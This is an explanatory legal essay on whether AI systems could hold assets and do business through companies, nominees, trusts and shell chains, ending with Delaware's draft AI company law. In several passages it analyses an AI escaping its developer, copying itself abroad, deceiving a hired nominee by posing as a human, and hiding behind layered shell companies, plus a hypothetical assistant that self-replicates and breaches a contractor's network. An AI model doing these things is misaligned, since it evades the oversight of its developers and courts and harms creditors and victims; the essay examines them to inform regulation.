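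The European Union has gone furthest in requiring countries to accept one another's companies. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark could not refuse to register the Danish branch of a British company, even though the company did no business in Britain and meant to do all its business through the branch. Its owners had formed it in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital rule.

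Germany and several other European countries have traditionally applied the "real seat" doctrine, under which a company must be formed where its headquarters actually are. The doctrine has mattered since Britain left the EU, although LoPucki thought it had little practical importance because companies could move their registration to a country with treaty protection. In 2021 a Munich court held that a British limited company run from Germany no longer counted there as a limited company. German law would treat it as a partnership or, if it had a single owner, as that owner's personal business, which would make the owner liable for its debts. If the company had no human behind it, a German court might find neither a legal person nor anyone to hold liable. An American company is safer because a 1954 treaty between the United States and Germany probably entitles it to recognition.

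Treaties and court rulings of this kind developed around companies with owners. Bayern and colleagues suggest that countries recognise one another's company forms because they know the forms and what people use them for. A Berlin court that routinely accepts Delaware LLCs might hesitate to recognise one with no members.

A company can also change its home law without moving its premises or staff. It can sell everything it has to a new company formed elsewhere and then dissolve, or it can merge into the new company. Many jurisdictions also permit conversion, in which a company becomes a company of another state by filing documents and keeps its contracts and property. Delaware and Nevada let a company from outside the United States become one of theirs while remaining registered at home. Six of LoPucki's eight jurisdictions allowed companies to move both in and out by at least one of these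 methods, while China and Japan allowed none. Britain has since lost access to the EU's merger procedure by leaving the EU.

Moving a company would be easier for a program than for a human owner. If Clara moves her company's registration out of Wyoming but keeps living in Cheyenne, Wyoming's courts can still summon her. LoPucki points out that a program can control a new company abroad through a copy of itself, leaving no person behind for the courts to summon.

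### Competition for registrations

Governments earn money by registering companies, and founders can choose where to register. In 1993 the Yale law professor Roberta Romano called the resulting competition among American states the "genius of American corporate law", because it pushes states to offer what investors want. LoPucki thinks it leads to no meaningful regulation at all, because rules restrict companies, which makes the government with the fewest rules the most attractive place to register.

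Bayern has written that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked companies run by software. LoPucki replies that few legislatures would want to lose the fees or look unfriendly to business. If one did act, founders could form their companies in another jurisdiction, and existing companies could move there. On this view, a ban would be ineffective until nearly every jurisdiction had adopted it.

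He illustrates the problem with ten jurisdictions that are each considering a ban, with a 90% chance of adoption in each. If a program had a company in all ten, one company would survive on average (10 × 0.1 = 1). If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that every jurisdiction adopts the ban is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one company survives about 65% of the time. With fifty jurisdictions, that chance exceeds 99%. But legislatures copy one another and react to the same scandals, so their decisions are not fully independent. If all ten were certain to follow a single international decision, the chance that any company survived would be only 10%, however many companies the program had. LoPucki's argument is therefore strong when states act alone but much weaker when they act together.

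Wyoming competes openly for this business. Wyoming Public Media's *Wyoming continues its nation leading crusade into crypto* (2024) reported that the state had enacted about 30 crypto-friendly laws since 2019 and could become a hub for technology companies, as Delaware is for corporations. Yet Wyoming added its human-control rule when practitioners were asking for lighter regulation, so competition evidently does not prevent every restriction. LoPucki could fairly answer that Wyoming gave up very little, since a founder who dislikes the rule can register an ordinary LLC with the same office.

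### What a host country can demand

LoPucki accepts that a country that cannot control where companies are formed can still set terms for those that want to do business on its territory. A government can seize a foreign company's local assets, and American states may exclude companies formed elsewhere as long as they do not interfere with interstate commerce. But he objects that governments rarely use this power to regulate how a company is run. American states typically ask a company formed in another state or country for its name, a registered agent and a fee.

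California, Japan and India go further with some foreign companies whose business or ownership is mainly local. California applies its own rules on shareholder meetings and the election of directors. LoPucki thinks such rules would hardly hinder a company controlled by software, because any directors and shareholders it had would only be carrying out the program's instructions. He is right about those rules, but a host country could choose more relevant ones. Japan already requires a foreign company that does continuous business there to appoint representatives, at least one of whom must live in Japan. A host country could also require that a human control the company, as Wyoming does, without needing other governments to agree. If Japan did this, a company that wanted to lease a warehouse in Osaka could not avoid the requirement by moving its registration from Delaware to the Cayman Islands.

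A country has more trouble enforcing conditions on a foreign company that needs nothing local. A program that rents out online storage could serve customers in Osaka from servers in another country, and Japan would have to act through the payment firms and banks that handle the customers' money. EU members also have less freedom to set conditions for one another's companies. In 2003 the European Court of Justice struck down extra Dutch requirements for companies formed elsewhere in the EU but doing business mainly in the Netherlands. A member state may still defend a restriction as necessary to protect an important public interest, such as preventing fraud. Unless the court accepted on that ground a rule requiring human control, software-run companies formed in one lenient member state could operate in all the others.

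## Nominee directors and chains of companies

Where company law requires directors to be human, as Germany's does, an AI system would have to find a person willing to fill the post. Firms in most financial centres already form companies for clients and supply each company with an address, directors and shareholders. Most of their clients are people with lawful reasons for using these services.

### What formation agents and nominees do

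A company-formation agent files the documents that create a company and then, for a yearly fee, usually handles its official mail and filings. Many agents also sell the services of nominees.

Nominee shareholders are routine on the stock market. One firm, Cede & Co., is the registered owner of most publicly traded American shares, which it holds for the banks and brokers whose customers bought them. In a small private company, the nominee typically signs a declaration of trust acknowledging that the shares belong in substance to the client. If Boris signs one for Anna, the company's books list him as the shareholder, but she can demand the shares and a court will make him hand them over.

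The term "nominee director" has two meanings. It can mean a director chosen by an investor who, for example, bought a fifth of the company and negotiated the right to choose one. Everyone on the board knows who chose that director. It can also mean a person whom a formation agent supplies to lend a name and signature while the client runs the business. Some clients want privacy from competitors or relatives, and others need a director who lives in the country, as Singapore requires. The client often receives a power of attorney to sign for the company, and sometimes an undated resignation letter signed by the nominee.

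### The nominee's own liability

A nominee director has the same legal duties as any other director. In 1990 the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, held that directors a bank had appointed to a company's board had to ignore the bank's interests and wishes when acting as directors. British directors must also exercise independent judgement and reasonable care. A nominee may follow a client's instructions only after deciding that they are good for the company, and a private promise to obey is no defence.

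Courts enforce these duties unevenly. In 1999 an English judge disqualified a resident of Sark, in the Channel Islands, who had been a director of more than a thousand companies and had left others to run them. In 2011 a Cayman Islands judge ordered the brother and stepfather of a hedge fund's manager to pay $111 million because, as directors of the fund, they had signed papers without supervising it before it collapsed. An appeal court reversed the order in 2015 because, although the two men had been negligent, the fund's rules made directors liable only for wilful neglect.

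Punishing a nominee may also bring investigators no closer to the client. In December 2009 Thai officials found about 35 tonnes of North Korean weapons on a cargo plane in Bangkok. SP Trading, a New Zealand company, had leased the plane, and its director, Lu Zhang, worked at a Burger King in Auckland. A formation agent called GT Group had recruited her to front companies for a small fee each. A New Zealand court convicted her of putting false addresses on company forms, but nobody showed that she knew about the weapons. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman use GT Group to argue that formation agents, more than governments, determine whether anyone can trace a company to its owner.

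British law can hold the client responsible as a shadow director, a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. Professional advisers do not count. Shadow directors owe the company many of a director's duties. A court can ban them from managing companies and can make them contribute to the company's debts if they let it keep trading when insolvency was unavoidable. American courts hold some of the same people responsible in other ways, for instance by imposing duties on controlling shareholders.

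### When the instructions come from an AI system

Under British law, an AI system cannot be a shadow director, because the definition requires a person. A court might treat the system's operator as the shadow director, by the reasoning that made Air Canada liable for what its chatbot said, but it would have to find that the AI's instructions were legally the operator's own. That seems plausible for a firm that told its agent to run a subsidiary, but much less so for a developer whose model had copied itself to someone else's servers. If no operator could be found, the nominee would be the only person answerable for the directors' decisions.

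The nominee would also have more freedom to betray the client. Suppose that Boris agrees to follow an AI system's instructions for $1,000 a month, and the system sends him $200,000 in cryptocurrency. He forms a company, pays the money in, becomes its only shareholder and director, and rents a warehouse in its name. After three months he stops answering the system's messages.

The AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a party to a contract or sue for breach of one. It cannot claim the shares as Anna could, because it cannot be the beneficiary of a declaration of trust. A power of attorney would give it no authority either. If it obtained an undated resignation letter, it might have someone file the letter, but Boris would still own the shares and could reappoint himself.

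Whether Boris may keep the money depends mainly on where it came from. If a software firm's agent earned the $200,000 while working for that firm, the firm has a good claim to it. If the system stole the money, the victims have a good claim, and Boris may be guilty of money laundering. If a human admirer gave it for the AI's benefit, it would generally go back to the giver under English law, because the trust would fail without a valid beneficiary. If nobody with a better claim comes forward, Boris in practice owns the money through the company. Once the company has paid its landlord and other creditors, he can pay himself the rest as a dividend.

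Human criminals are in a stronger position than this. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court let a man recover £620,000 he had paid for an illegal insider-trading scheme that never went ahead. Criminals also choose nominees who are unlikely to cheat them. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a joint study by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, identifies informal nominees, or "straw men", as a key vulnerability. These nominees are typically spouses, children, other relatives and business associates. An AI system has no relatives, so it would need to hire strangers.

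The AI system could still give a stranger reasons to stay loyal, such as regular pay. It could also keep most of its money in cryptocurrency and release only what the company needed each month, which would limit how much cash Boris could steal. That would not protect a building or a long lease, which the company has to hold in its own name.

Deception might work better. If Boris believes that his client is a consultant called Daniel, the agreement is probably just as worthless in law, because Daniel does not exist. But until Boris finds out, he may behave well because he expects Daniel to sue him if he doesn't. LoPucki argues that a company gives an algorithm an identity behind which it can hide its nature while it trades, and a nominee's fear of a lawsuit is one reason to hide it.

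A company could also be the client. If a memberless LLC were valid, it could hire Boris under a contract enforceable in its own name, and the shares he held would belong in substance to the LLC. The arrangement would be only as secure as the LLC, and Boris's lawyer would argue that the LLC had dissolved when its last member left, or that nobody had authority to sue on its behalf.

*The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes blockchain infrastructure for AI agents, argues that agents still depend on human directors or beneficiaries even when they use shell companies or trusts. This is true when an AI system relies on nominees, and under most countries' company law. But it is too broad as a general rule, because some American company forms may need no human director and some trusts have no beneficiary.

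### Trusts without beneficiaries

In a trust, one person, the trustee, owns property and must use it for another, the beneficiary, who can sue if the trustee misuses it. English law has long required a private trust to have a beneficiary. In the leading case, from 1804, a woman left her estate to the Bishop of Durham for whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he approved. The judge refused to uphold the gift because "there must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance". Without such a person, nobody could sue a trustee who misspent the money.

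A trust for an AI system's benefit ordinarily fails because the system cannot enforce it. Charitable trusts are an exception because a public official, such as the attorney general, can enforce them, but they must benefit the public.

American legislatures have made another exception for pets. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley tried to leave $12 million to her Maltese, Trouble, and a judge cut the sum to $2 million (*Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, 2026). Under the usual statute, the will or a court names a person to enforce the trust. The trust ends when the animal dies, and the court can take back money that the animal does not need. The paper calls the pet trust an imperfect model for AI. Both limits would be hard to apply, because software has no natural lifespan and an AI system that can always use more computing power has no obvious level of need. The paper also raises the question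 of whether AI systems could together hold enough assets to influence markets or politics. It suggests that current law may offer only contracts that keep a service going and a limited authority to pay expenses.

Purpose trusts, which hold property for a stated purpose, come closer. A human enforcer can sue the trustee in place of a beneficiary. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, allows these trusts for up to 21 years, while Bermuda, Jersey and the Cayman Islands let them last indefinitely. Lenders already use them to create "orphan" companies, for instance to own an aircraft, with a trustee holding the shares so that no bank or airline owns the company. The British Virgin Islands has a type of trust in which the trustee must generally keep a company's shares and leave its management to the directors.

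A human founder could try to use such a trust to own a company that an AI system runs. The trust's purpose would be to keep that system operating. No court appears to have ruled on such a purpose. Judges have rejected pointless purposes, such as an instruction in a will to block up rooms in a house for 20 years, which an English judge rejected in 1882. Running a useful service would be easier to defend. The trust document would also have to define what counts as the same system after its developer replaces the model.

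This arrangement would largely solve the problem with Boris, because the enforcer could sue a trustee who kept the assets. But it would put more people in charge. A Cayman purpose trust of this kind needs a licensed trust company as trustee, which must obey the courts and could lose its licence. The AI system would have no right to choose the trustee or the enforcer, and if they agreed to divert the money, it could not go to court. A purpose trust is therefore much better suited to a person who wants to endow an AI system than to a system trying to operate without human control.

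### Foundations without owners

Like the Swiss foundation, the private foundations of Liechtenstein and Panama have no owners, but they face lighter oversight and mainly serve wealthy families. Their founders may name beneficiaries instead of stating a purpose. A 2017 Cayman law lets a "foundation company" continue without members if it has a supervisor and a licensed local firm as its secretary. Cryptocurrency projects have used these companies widely.

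Cayman Islands law expressly allows a foundation company to continue without members, a possibility Bayern had to infer from American LLC statutes. Such a company must have a supervisor and a secretary. Its directors also owe it duties, and nothing in the law transfers those duties to software. A foundation company could let a program make its business decisions, but the people involved in running the company would be able to stop the program and might be liable if they ignored its crimes.

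A foundation's named beneficiary may not know that the foundation exists. Leaked files from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca showed that the firm had named the Red Cross, without its knowledge, as a beneficiary of foundations that held shares in hundreds of offshore companies. A beneficiary in that position is no more able to enforce a foundation's rules than an AI system would be.

### Truth Terminal

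The best-known attempt to hold assets on behalf of an AI involves Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey built by training an open Llama model on his conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The bot's jokes on X inspired strangers to create a cryptocurrency token called Goatseus Maximus in October 2024. Admirers sent it some of the tokens, which soon rose in value to more than $1 million.

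Truth Terminal was less independent than headlines about an "AI millionaire" implied. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey explains that he chose among the model's possible continuations and steered it towards novel ones. He also says the model persuaded him to act on its behalf. He therefore resembled a nominee, except that he had created the model he acted for and helped to choose its words.

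The bot's money had a more formal arrangement, but the sources for it are weak. All Global News' *Truth Terminal* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen sent the bot an unconditional grant of $50,000 in bitcoin in July 2024. Ayrey and a group called the Truth Terminal council both had to approve withdrawals from the bot's wallet, which held about $37.5 million around the end of that year. According to IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopaedia, Ayrey said in October 2024 that he planned to move the bot's wallets to legal entities such as trusts. He also disclosed that he held 1.25 million Goatseus Maximus tokens. It is unclear which entity, if any, came to own the bot's wallets, or what its rules were.

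Joint approval protects the money against one dishonest person, but it does not make the bot the owner. Andreessen's bitcoin had to pass to a legal person or remain his. The most likely recipients were Ayrey and perhaps the council, since they controlled the wallet. Because the grant was unconditional, Andreessen would have had little basis to complain if they had spent it on something else. The same people decided when to sell. Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, reports that Ayrey sold the bot's holdings of another token privately, on condition that the buyer hold them responsibly. The Truth Terminal case suggests that people will voluntarily look after a fortune for a program, but nobody appears to have tested whether a court would make them do so.

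### Chains of companies

Because one company can own another, a client can put several companies between a nominee and the assets. Bayern has compared legal personality to fire, because anyone who has it can pass it on. An AI system in control of one valid company could use it to form or buy more. Each company could enforce its rights against the one below, so the system would need to solve the problem of standing only for the top company.

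A chain that crosses borders hides its owner because each country's records usually identify only the next link. For example, a Ukrainian company called Tantalit held the estate of Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's president until 2014. An Austrian company owned nearly all of Tantalit, a London company held a stake in the Austrian one, and a Liechtenstein trust firm stood behind the London company. Journalists traced these links while Yanukovych was in power, but the public records did not lead to him. After he fled in February 2014, divers recovered about 200 folders of documents from the reservoir beside the house.

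Official investigators can demand records that journalists cannot, but they generally have to ask each foreign government for help, and they learn from each country's answer which country to ask next. Suppose each request takes eight months. Tracing a chain of four foreign companies then takes 32 months, or 40 if the owner adds a fifth in the meantime. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to form.

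Investigators can also look for a human owner by checking who uses the property and spends the money. Yanukovych lived in his house, and corrupt officials buy yachts and pay school fees. An AI system would leave fewer such traces, although it would still have to pay for computing. If a chain ended in a company with no human behind it, investigators could not easily tell that they had reached the end, and might conclude that they had missed a document.

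Long chains also bring expenses and risks for the owner. Every company needs an agent and must pay annual fees, and many need a director who might talk, steal or answer a subpoena. LoPucki imagines an algorithm that launders its income through layers of shell companies, but each layer in a country that requires a human officer would add another person who could do these things.

### How often companies hide the owners of dirty money

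*The Puppet Masters* (2011), a study by the Stolen Asset Recovery Initiative (StAR), which is run by the World Bank and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, examined 213 cases of grand corruption from about 30 years. In 150 of them, or 70%, a company, trust or similar entity at least partly hid who owned the money. Truthout reported that about $50 billion was at stake in those 150 cases. Emile van der Does de Willebois, who worked on the study, told the press that a corporate structure turned up in almost every big case.

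The 70% covers only cases that somebody discovered and documented, so the true share could be higher if other owners hid well enough to escape notice. It also does not show that most shell companies are corrupt, just as the use of cars in most bank robberies would not show that most drivers are robbers.

The Panama Papers of 2016 came from a single supplier, Mossack Fonseca, and covered about 214,000 offshore entities. Journalists found more than 140 politicians and public officials among the people connected to those entities. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) wrongly describes the officials as using all 214,000.

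Mossack Fonseca often did not know who really owned the companies it formed. In a 2015 internal check included in the leaked files, it could identify the owners of only 204 of the 14,086 companies it had formed in the Seychelles, about 1.4%. A second leak in 2018 showed that after the scandal it still could not identify the owners of more than 70% of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands. Intermediaries such as banks and lawyers had often bought the companies for their own clients. An AI system could have been one of those clients without the firm knowing. In 2024 a Panamanian court acquitted the firm's surviving founder and his co-defendants of money laundering, partly because of doubts about how prosecutors had handled the electronic evidence.

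The FATF–Egmont Group study examined 106 cases supplied by governments. A large majority involved nominees, and most involved professional intermediaries such as lawyers, accountants and formation agents. The study judged about half of those intermediaries to be complicit, and many of the others were careless or deceived. Only four intermediaries had reported their suspicions as the international standards require. Lawyers were often unwitting, while accountants were the most likely to be complicit and to have designed the scheme. Formation agents were the most common intermediaries, but they usually carried out someone else's plan.

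These cases may understate how often professionals speak up, because a scheme that a lawyer refused or reported at the outset would be less likely to become a case study. Most of the criminal owners in the sample combined indirect control, through companies and other people, with some direct control, and only a few relied on indirect control alone. An AI system cannot be a shareholder or sign at a bank, so it would have to rely entirely on indirect control.

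In *Signatures for Sale*, a World Bank study of nominee services, Nielson and Sharman (2022) call nominees a major but underappreciated weak point. They want governments to make nominees disclose their role. They also want governments to assess how well the rules work across several countries at once, because a nominee in one country often serves a company from another.

### What formation agents do when a stranger writes

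Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman emailed agents in 2010 and 2011 to measure how many would turn a suspicious client away, which case studies cannot show. Through Google searches for every country, they found 3,773 firms that formed companies, 1,785 of them American. They posed as 21 invented consultants from countries in regions including northern Europe, West Africa and Central Asia, and gave each the most common male name in his country. Each consultant wrote that he wanted a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers sent a reminder after about a week to firms that did not answer, and emailed most firms again as a different consultant at least three months later.

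The team then sorted the outcomes by whether the firm demanded photo identification, usually a copy of a passport, and whether the copy had to be certified. Findley, Gullo and colleagues compare the results with those of a second round of about 5,400 approaches in 2020 and 2021.

| Outcome | First round (7,146 approaches) | Second round (about 5,400 approaches) |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
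| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified identification accepted | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 616 replies (22%) offered a company without requiring any identification. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary by a network of researchers who run field experiments, reports that 48% of replies failed to demand proper identification, which includes firms that would accept an uncertified copy.

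Untraceable companies were easier to get in rich countries than in the tax havens those countries criticise. A customer had to approach about 10 firms to find one in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, compared with 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in offshore centres. Most American firms ignored the emails, but 274 of the 660 that replied (42%) offered a company without asking for identification. Firms in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were especially lax.

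The strictness of the law explained part of the difference. Findley, Gullo and colleagues compared the 2010 results with a score for each jurisdiction's rules on financial secrecy and money laundering. They describe the relationship as relatively strong, but the score accounted for only about a sixth of the variation (r² = 0.17). The United States was by far the most important outlier, with practice much worse than its rules.

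A decade later the average customer needed 10 approaches instead of 11. Findley, Gullo and colleagues are cautious about this decline, because the second search for firms was more thorough and the industry had changed, notably with the closure of Mossack Fonseca. They are more confident that a decade of new rules had brought no visible improvement. In both rounds the firms paid little attention to how risky a customer looked, although international standards require more care with risky customers.

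All the customers in this experiment were fictitious, and they got their offers entirely by email. Current AI systems can easily write such emails. A person may give up after ten approaches, but a program could send 25 about as easily as 10, so the better record of the offshore centres would hardly slow it down. Firms that accept an uncertified scan offer only modest protection against a customer who can fabricate a document. Together with the firms that asked for nothing, they account for about 19% of approaches in each round.

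The researchers stopped once firms had answered their question about documents, so they did not learn how many would have asked for more before filing the papers. They also measured access to a company, which is cheaper and easier to get than a bank account for it.

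## Company forms proposed for AI agents, and laws that bar AI from owning property

Ordinary companies are easy to buy anonymously. Some officials and scholars want AI agents to do business instead through a special kind of company whose owner, money and software are on record. Idaho and Utah have instead barred AI from being a legal person. People can still buy ordinary LLCs under either approach.

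### The argument for a legal identity

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, founder of the AI compliance startup Norm Ai, argued for a special company form for AI agents in July 2026. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), they argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail and that the state should "wrap AI in legal form". If an agent has its own company, a victim can sue that company and a court can seize its assets. They expect that if agents have no legal way to operate in the United States, the business will move offshore, onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.

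The argument for having AI agents act through registered companies is strongest when nobody can tell which AI system caused a harm or who it was working for. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that asks its AI assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI visits because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the software involved no longer exists, and no one claims the agent that approved the connection. If every agent had acted in the name of a registered company, investigators would at least have had a name to start with.

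A new legal person adds much less when the owner is known. Anyone whom Andon Market harms can already sue Andon Labs. A separate company for the shop would give that person another defendant, but one with less money to pay a claim if the owner's limited liability held.

The warning about business moving offshore has a similar limit. A swindler avoiding the courts would not stay in Delaware to join a supervised test, and an AI system that had escaped from its developer would not apply for one. Most people who register will be those who would have answered a lawsuit anyway. Rules for them could still be worthwhile, since law-abiding firms will run many agents, which will make expensive mistakes.

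### How Delaware's draft would work

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026, text of 2 June) would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), at first only within a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised test in which officials can waive some state rules. An AIC would have exactly one member and one manager. The manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that acts towards set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention".

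The manager runs the business and can bind the company as its agent, a role that American agency law ordinarily denies to software. The manager must record every action it takes. The member chooses the manager and may change its training. If the AIC loses its manager, the member must designate another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

An AIC may do any lawful business except banking, but only within the purpose stated in its public filing. The filing also names the member and discloses that an AI agent is in charge, and the company's name must include "AIC" or the full phrase. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at the agent's direction, but under the draft only the member may sue to enforce the company's rights. If a supplier cheated an AIC, the agent would have to persuade the member to go to court.

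**Capital.** Ordinary Delaware LLCs need no minimum capital. An AIC must be "adequately capitalized", which includes being able to pay its debts on time and having enough money for the kind of business it does. Two of the conditions are arithmetical:

total assets > total liabilities + minimum capital

cash ≥ minimum capital

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. If it were $100,000, an AIC with liabilities of $400,000, including those that may never fall due, would need more than $500,000 in assets, at least $100,000 of it in cash or something close to cash. The member would have to put in enough cash at the start and add more whenever the company fell short. The AIC could not pay out profits if that would take it below the minimum.

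**Disclosure.** Before dealing with anyone, an AIC in the test must identify its member and give its registration number, the test's expected end date and the officials who take complaints. It must also explain the member's protection from liability and state that Delaware does not endorse the business. Read literally, the draft bars an AIC from selling to individuals, because it allows testing only with a "counterparty", a term that covers only companies and other organisations. This may be a drafting accident, since the AIC must also tell counterparties where to take consumer complaints.

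**Knowledge and intent.** Fraud generally requires proof that someone knew a statement was false and meant another person to rely on it, which is hard to prove when no human made the statement. The draft therefore presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or "can derive from the structure, abilities, and training" it has. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences a prudent human would have foreseen.

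If an agent sells a used crane as safe although the maker's recall notice was in its training data, the buyer does not have to show that the notice affected the agent's answer. The AIC has to rebut the presumption, which could be very hard because a general-purpose model can work out a great many things if asked the right question. The presumption does not apply to the member.

### The liability shield

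Courts sometimes hold the owner of an ordinary LLC liable for its debts, either because the owner abused the company's separate status or because the company was acting as the owner's agent. Under the draft, a member would not be liable on either ground as long as the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. This would give a firm more certainty than forming a subsidiary.

The member loses the protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or lets it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. "Wilful" here covers even someone who only "should have known" that the conduct was of a prohibited kind, which is close to carelessness. The member also remains liable under other law for its own conduct, so a firm that carelessly gave its agent the password to a customer's account could still face a claim.

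These exceptions all depend on something the member did, knew or ought to have known. They do not help someone the agent harms unforeseeably while doing its authorised job. That person has a claim against the AIC, but can recover no more than the AIC has.

The member's duty to top up the company has no ceiling, and a creditor may enforce it. Suppose an AIC with $600,000 in assets, no debts and the same $100,000 minimum loses a lawsuit for $5 million. It now needs assets of more than $5.1 million, so its member must contribute over $4.5 million, and the winner of the lawsuit can pursue the member for it. Yet the draft also provides that a member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. A judge would have to decide which provision prevails. This conflict is one good reason to doubt that the form would give owners the protection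 they expect, which the law professor Ann Lipton has also questioned, as Jenkins (2026) notes in *Delaware Contemplates an "Artificial Intelligence Company"*.

Even if the member's duty is unlimited, a creditor can recover only what the member can pay. An applicant has to show that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but the draft sets no continuing test of the member's own finances. If the member is an LLC that no longer has any assets, the creditor has a valid claim but cannot collect on it.

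### The test period and how an AIC ends

The programme would run for 30 months, and each participant would have 24 months from registration to complete its test. A firm that registered in the twelfth month would therefore have at most 18 months before the programme closed. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

An AIC dissolves if its member decides to end it, if its operating agreement calls for it or if it has no member. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, can also dissolve one at the request of a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General. Possible grounds include too little capital, unlawful activity and going 30 days without an AI agent. The Secretary of State, who would administer the programme, could act faster and order a company dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe its member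 was about to break the rules.

This list does not include the end of the test. A participant must then stop offering its service and wind down the test, but the company could apparently continue to exist and keep anything it had bought. The draft does not specify what would happen to that property if the act expired first.

### Whether a human must stand behind an AIC

The rules for AICs block two ways of creating a company without people. An AIC dissolves if it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot provide otherwise, so it could not become a memberless company. An AIC also may not be the member of another AIC, so two of them could not own each other directly.

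But the member may be a Delaware LLC, and the draft does not require that LLC to have a human owner. During the sandbox test, every AIC's member would have to be another organisation, not a human. The general definition of a member includes individuals, but only entities may apply to the sandbox, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals.

A memberless LLC under a program's control would fit the definition of a member if it were valid, and so would an LLC that a nominee owned on paper. The ban on AICs owning AICs also seems to cover only direct membership, which would let an AIC own an ordinary LLC that was, in turn, that AIC's member.

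The draft includes a human "member representative", defined as an individual acting for the member. The AIC must give this person's name and contact details to its registered agent, and anyone who accepts the job consents to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts. The representative need not own or control anything, has no stated duty to supervise the agent and does not owe the company's debts, so Boris, the nominee paid $1,000 a month to follow instructions, could fill the role.

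The better safeguard is vetting by a committee of ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, which would decide which applicants to admit. Applicants must disclose the criminal convictions and regulatory troubles of their key personnel, and swear that they can shut the agent down. The committee can demand any other information and refuse anyone, and applicants cannot appeal. It seems very unlikely to admit an LLC that would not name its owners.

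This protection still depends on officials asking, usually within 30 days of the application, a question that the draft does not require them to ask. It also ends when the programme does. According to Spotlight Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that the state wants to "exit the AIC Act out of the sandbox" if the test goes well. If legislators then kept the company form but dropped the committee, nobody would check who owned the member.

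The member's control is also weaker than it looks. The member can dissolve the company at any time by default, but a founder could sign this power away in the operating agreement. During the test, the sworn ability to terminate the agent would make up for this. A permanent law should bar operating agreements from removing the member's power to dissolve the company and require a living human at the top of the chain, and each change would take one sentence.

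### Reception

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill. Legislators are expected to consider it when they return in January. It would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it would impose a tax of $1,000 a year for each AIC.

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, is the main author of the text. He told Spotlight Delaware that the owners' protection is the incentive to take part. Asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he chuckled, answered "fair enough" and said he did not think a company would do it.

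Critics have concentrated on that protection. Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY in *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* that there is no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might do. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". Patibanda-Sanchez responds that the state is trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. The draft partly supports her, since an AIC would face capital rules and disclosures that an ordinary LLC does not. But it defines who is liable partly by ruling out ways to hold the owner liable, and nobody has explained why owners of AI-run businesses need more of this protection than owners of other companies have.

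The secrecy is harder to defend, because if a sandbox is meant to produce evidence for legislators, outsiders should be able to check that evidence. Anything a participant sends to the officials, including reports of problems, would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and courts could not review the committee's decisions. The public could look up an AIC's name, member and purpose, but would depend on the committee's own reports to learn how the test had gone.

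Norm Ai's role in the project also raises a question about conflicts of interest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the framework as the work of a public-private partnership "led by Norm Ai". The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the programme wrote its public defence with the founder of a firm that is building it. Delaware's Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it is paying Norm Ai or what agreements they have. The state also has a financial interest, because company taxes and fees supply about a third of its revenue.

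James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware Governor Matt Meyer in a letter on 26 October for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI programmes, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

### The A-corp

Arbel and his co-authors propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would have to own directly. An LLC with no human owner could not qualify. Founders would disclose the owners, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land in many places.

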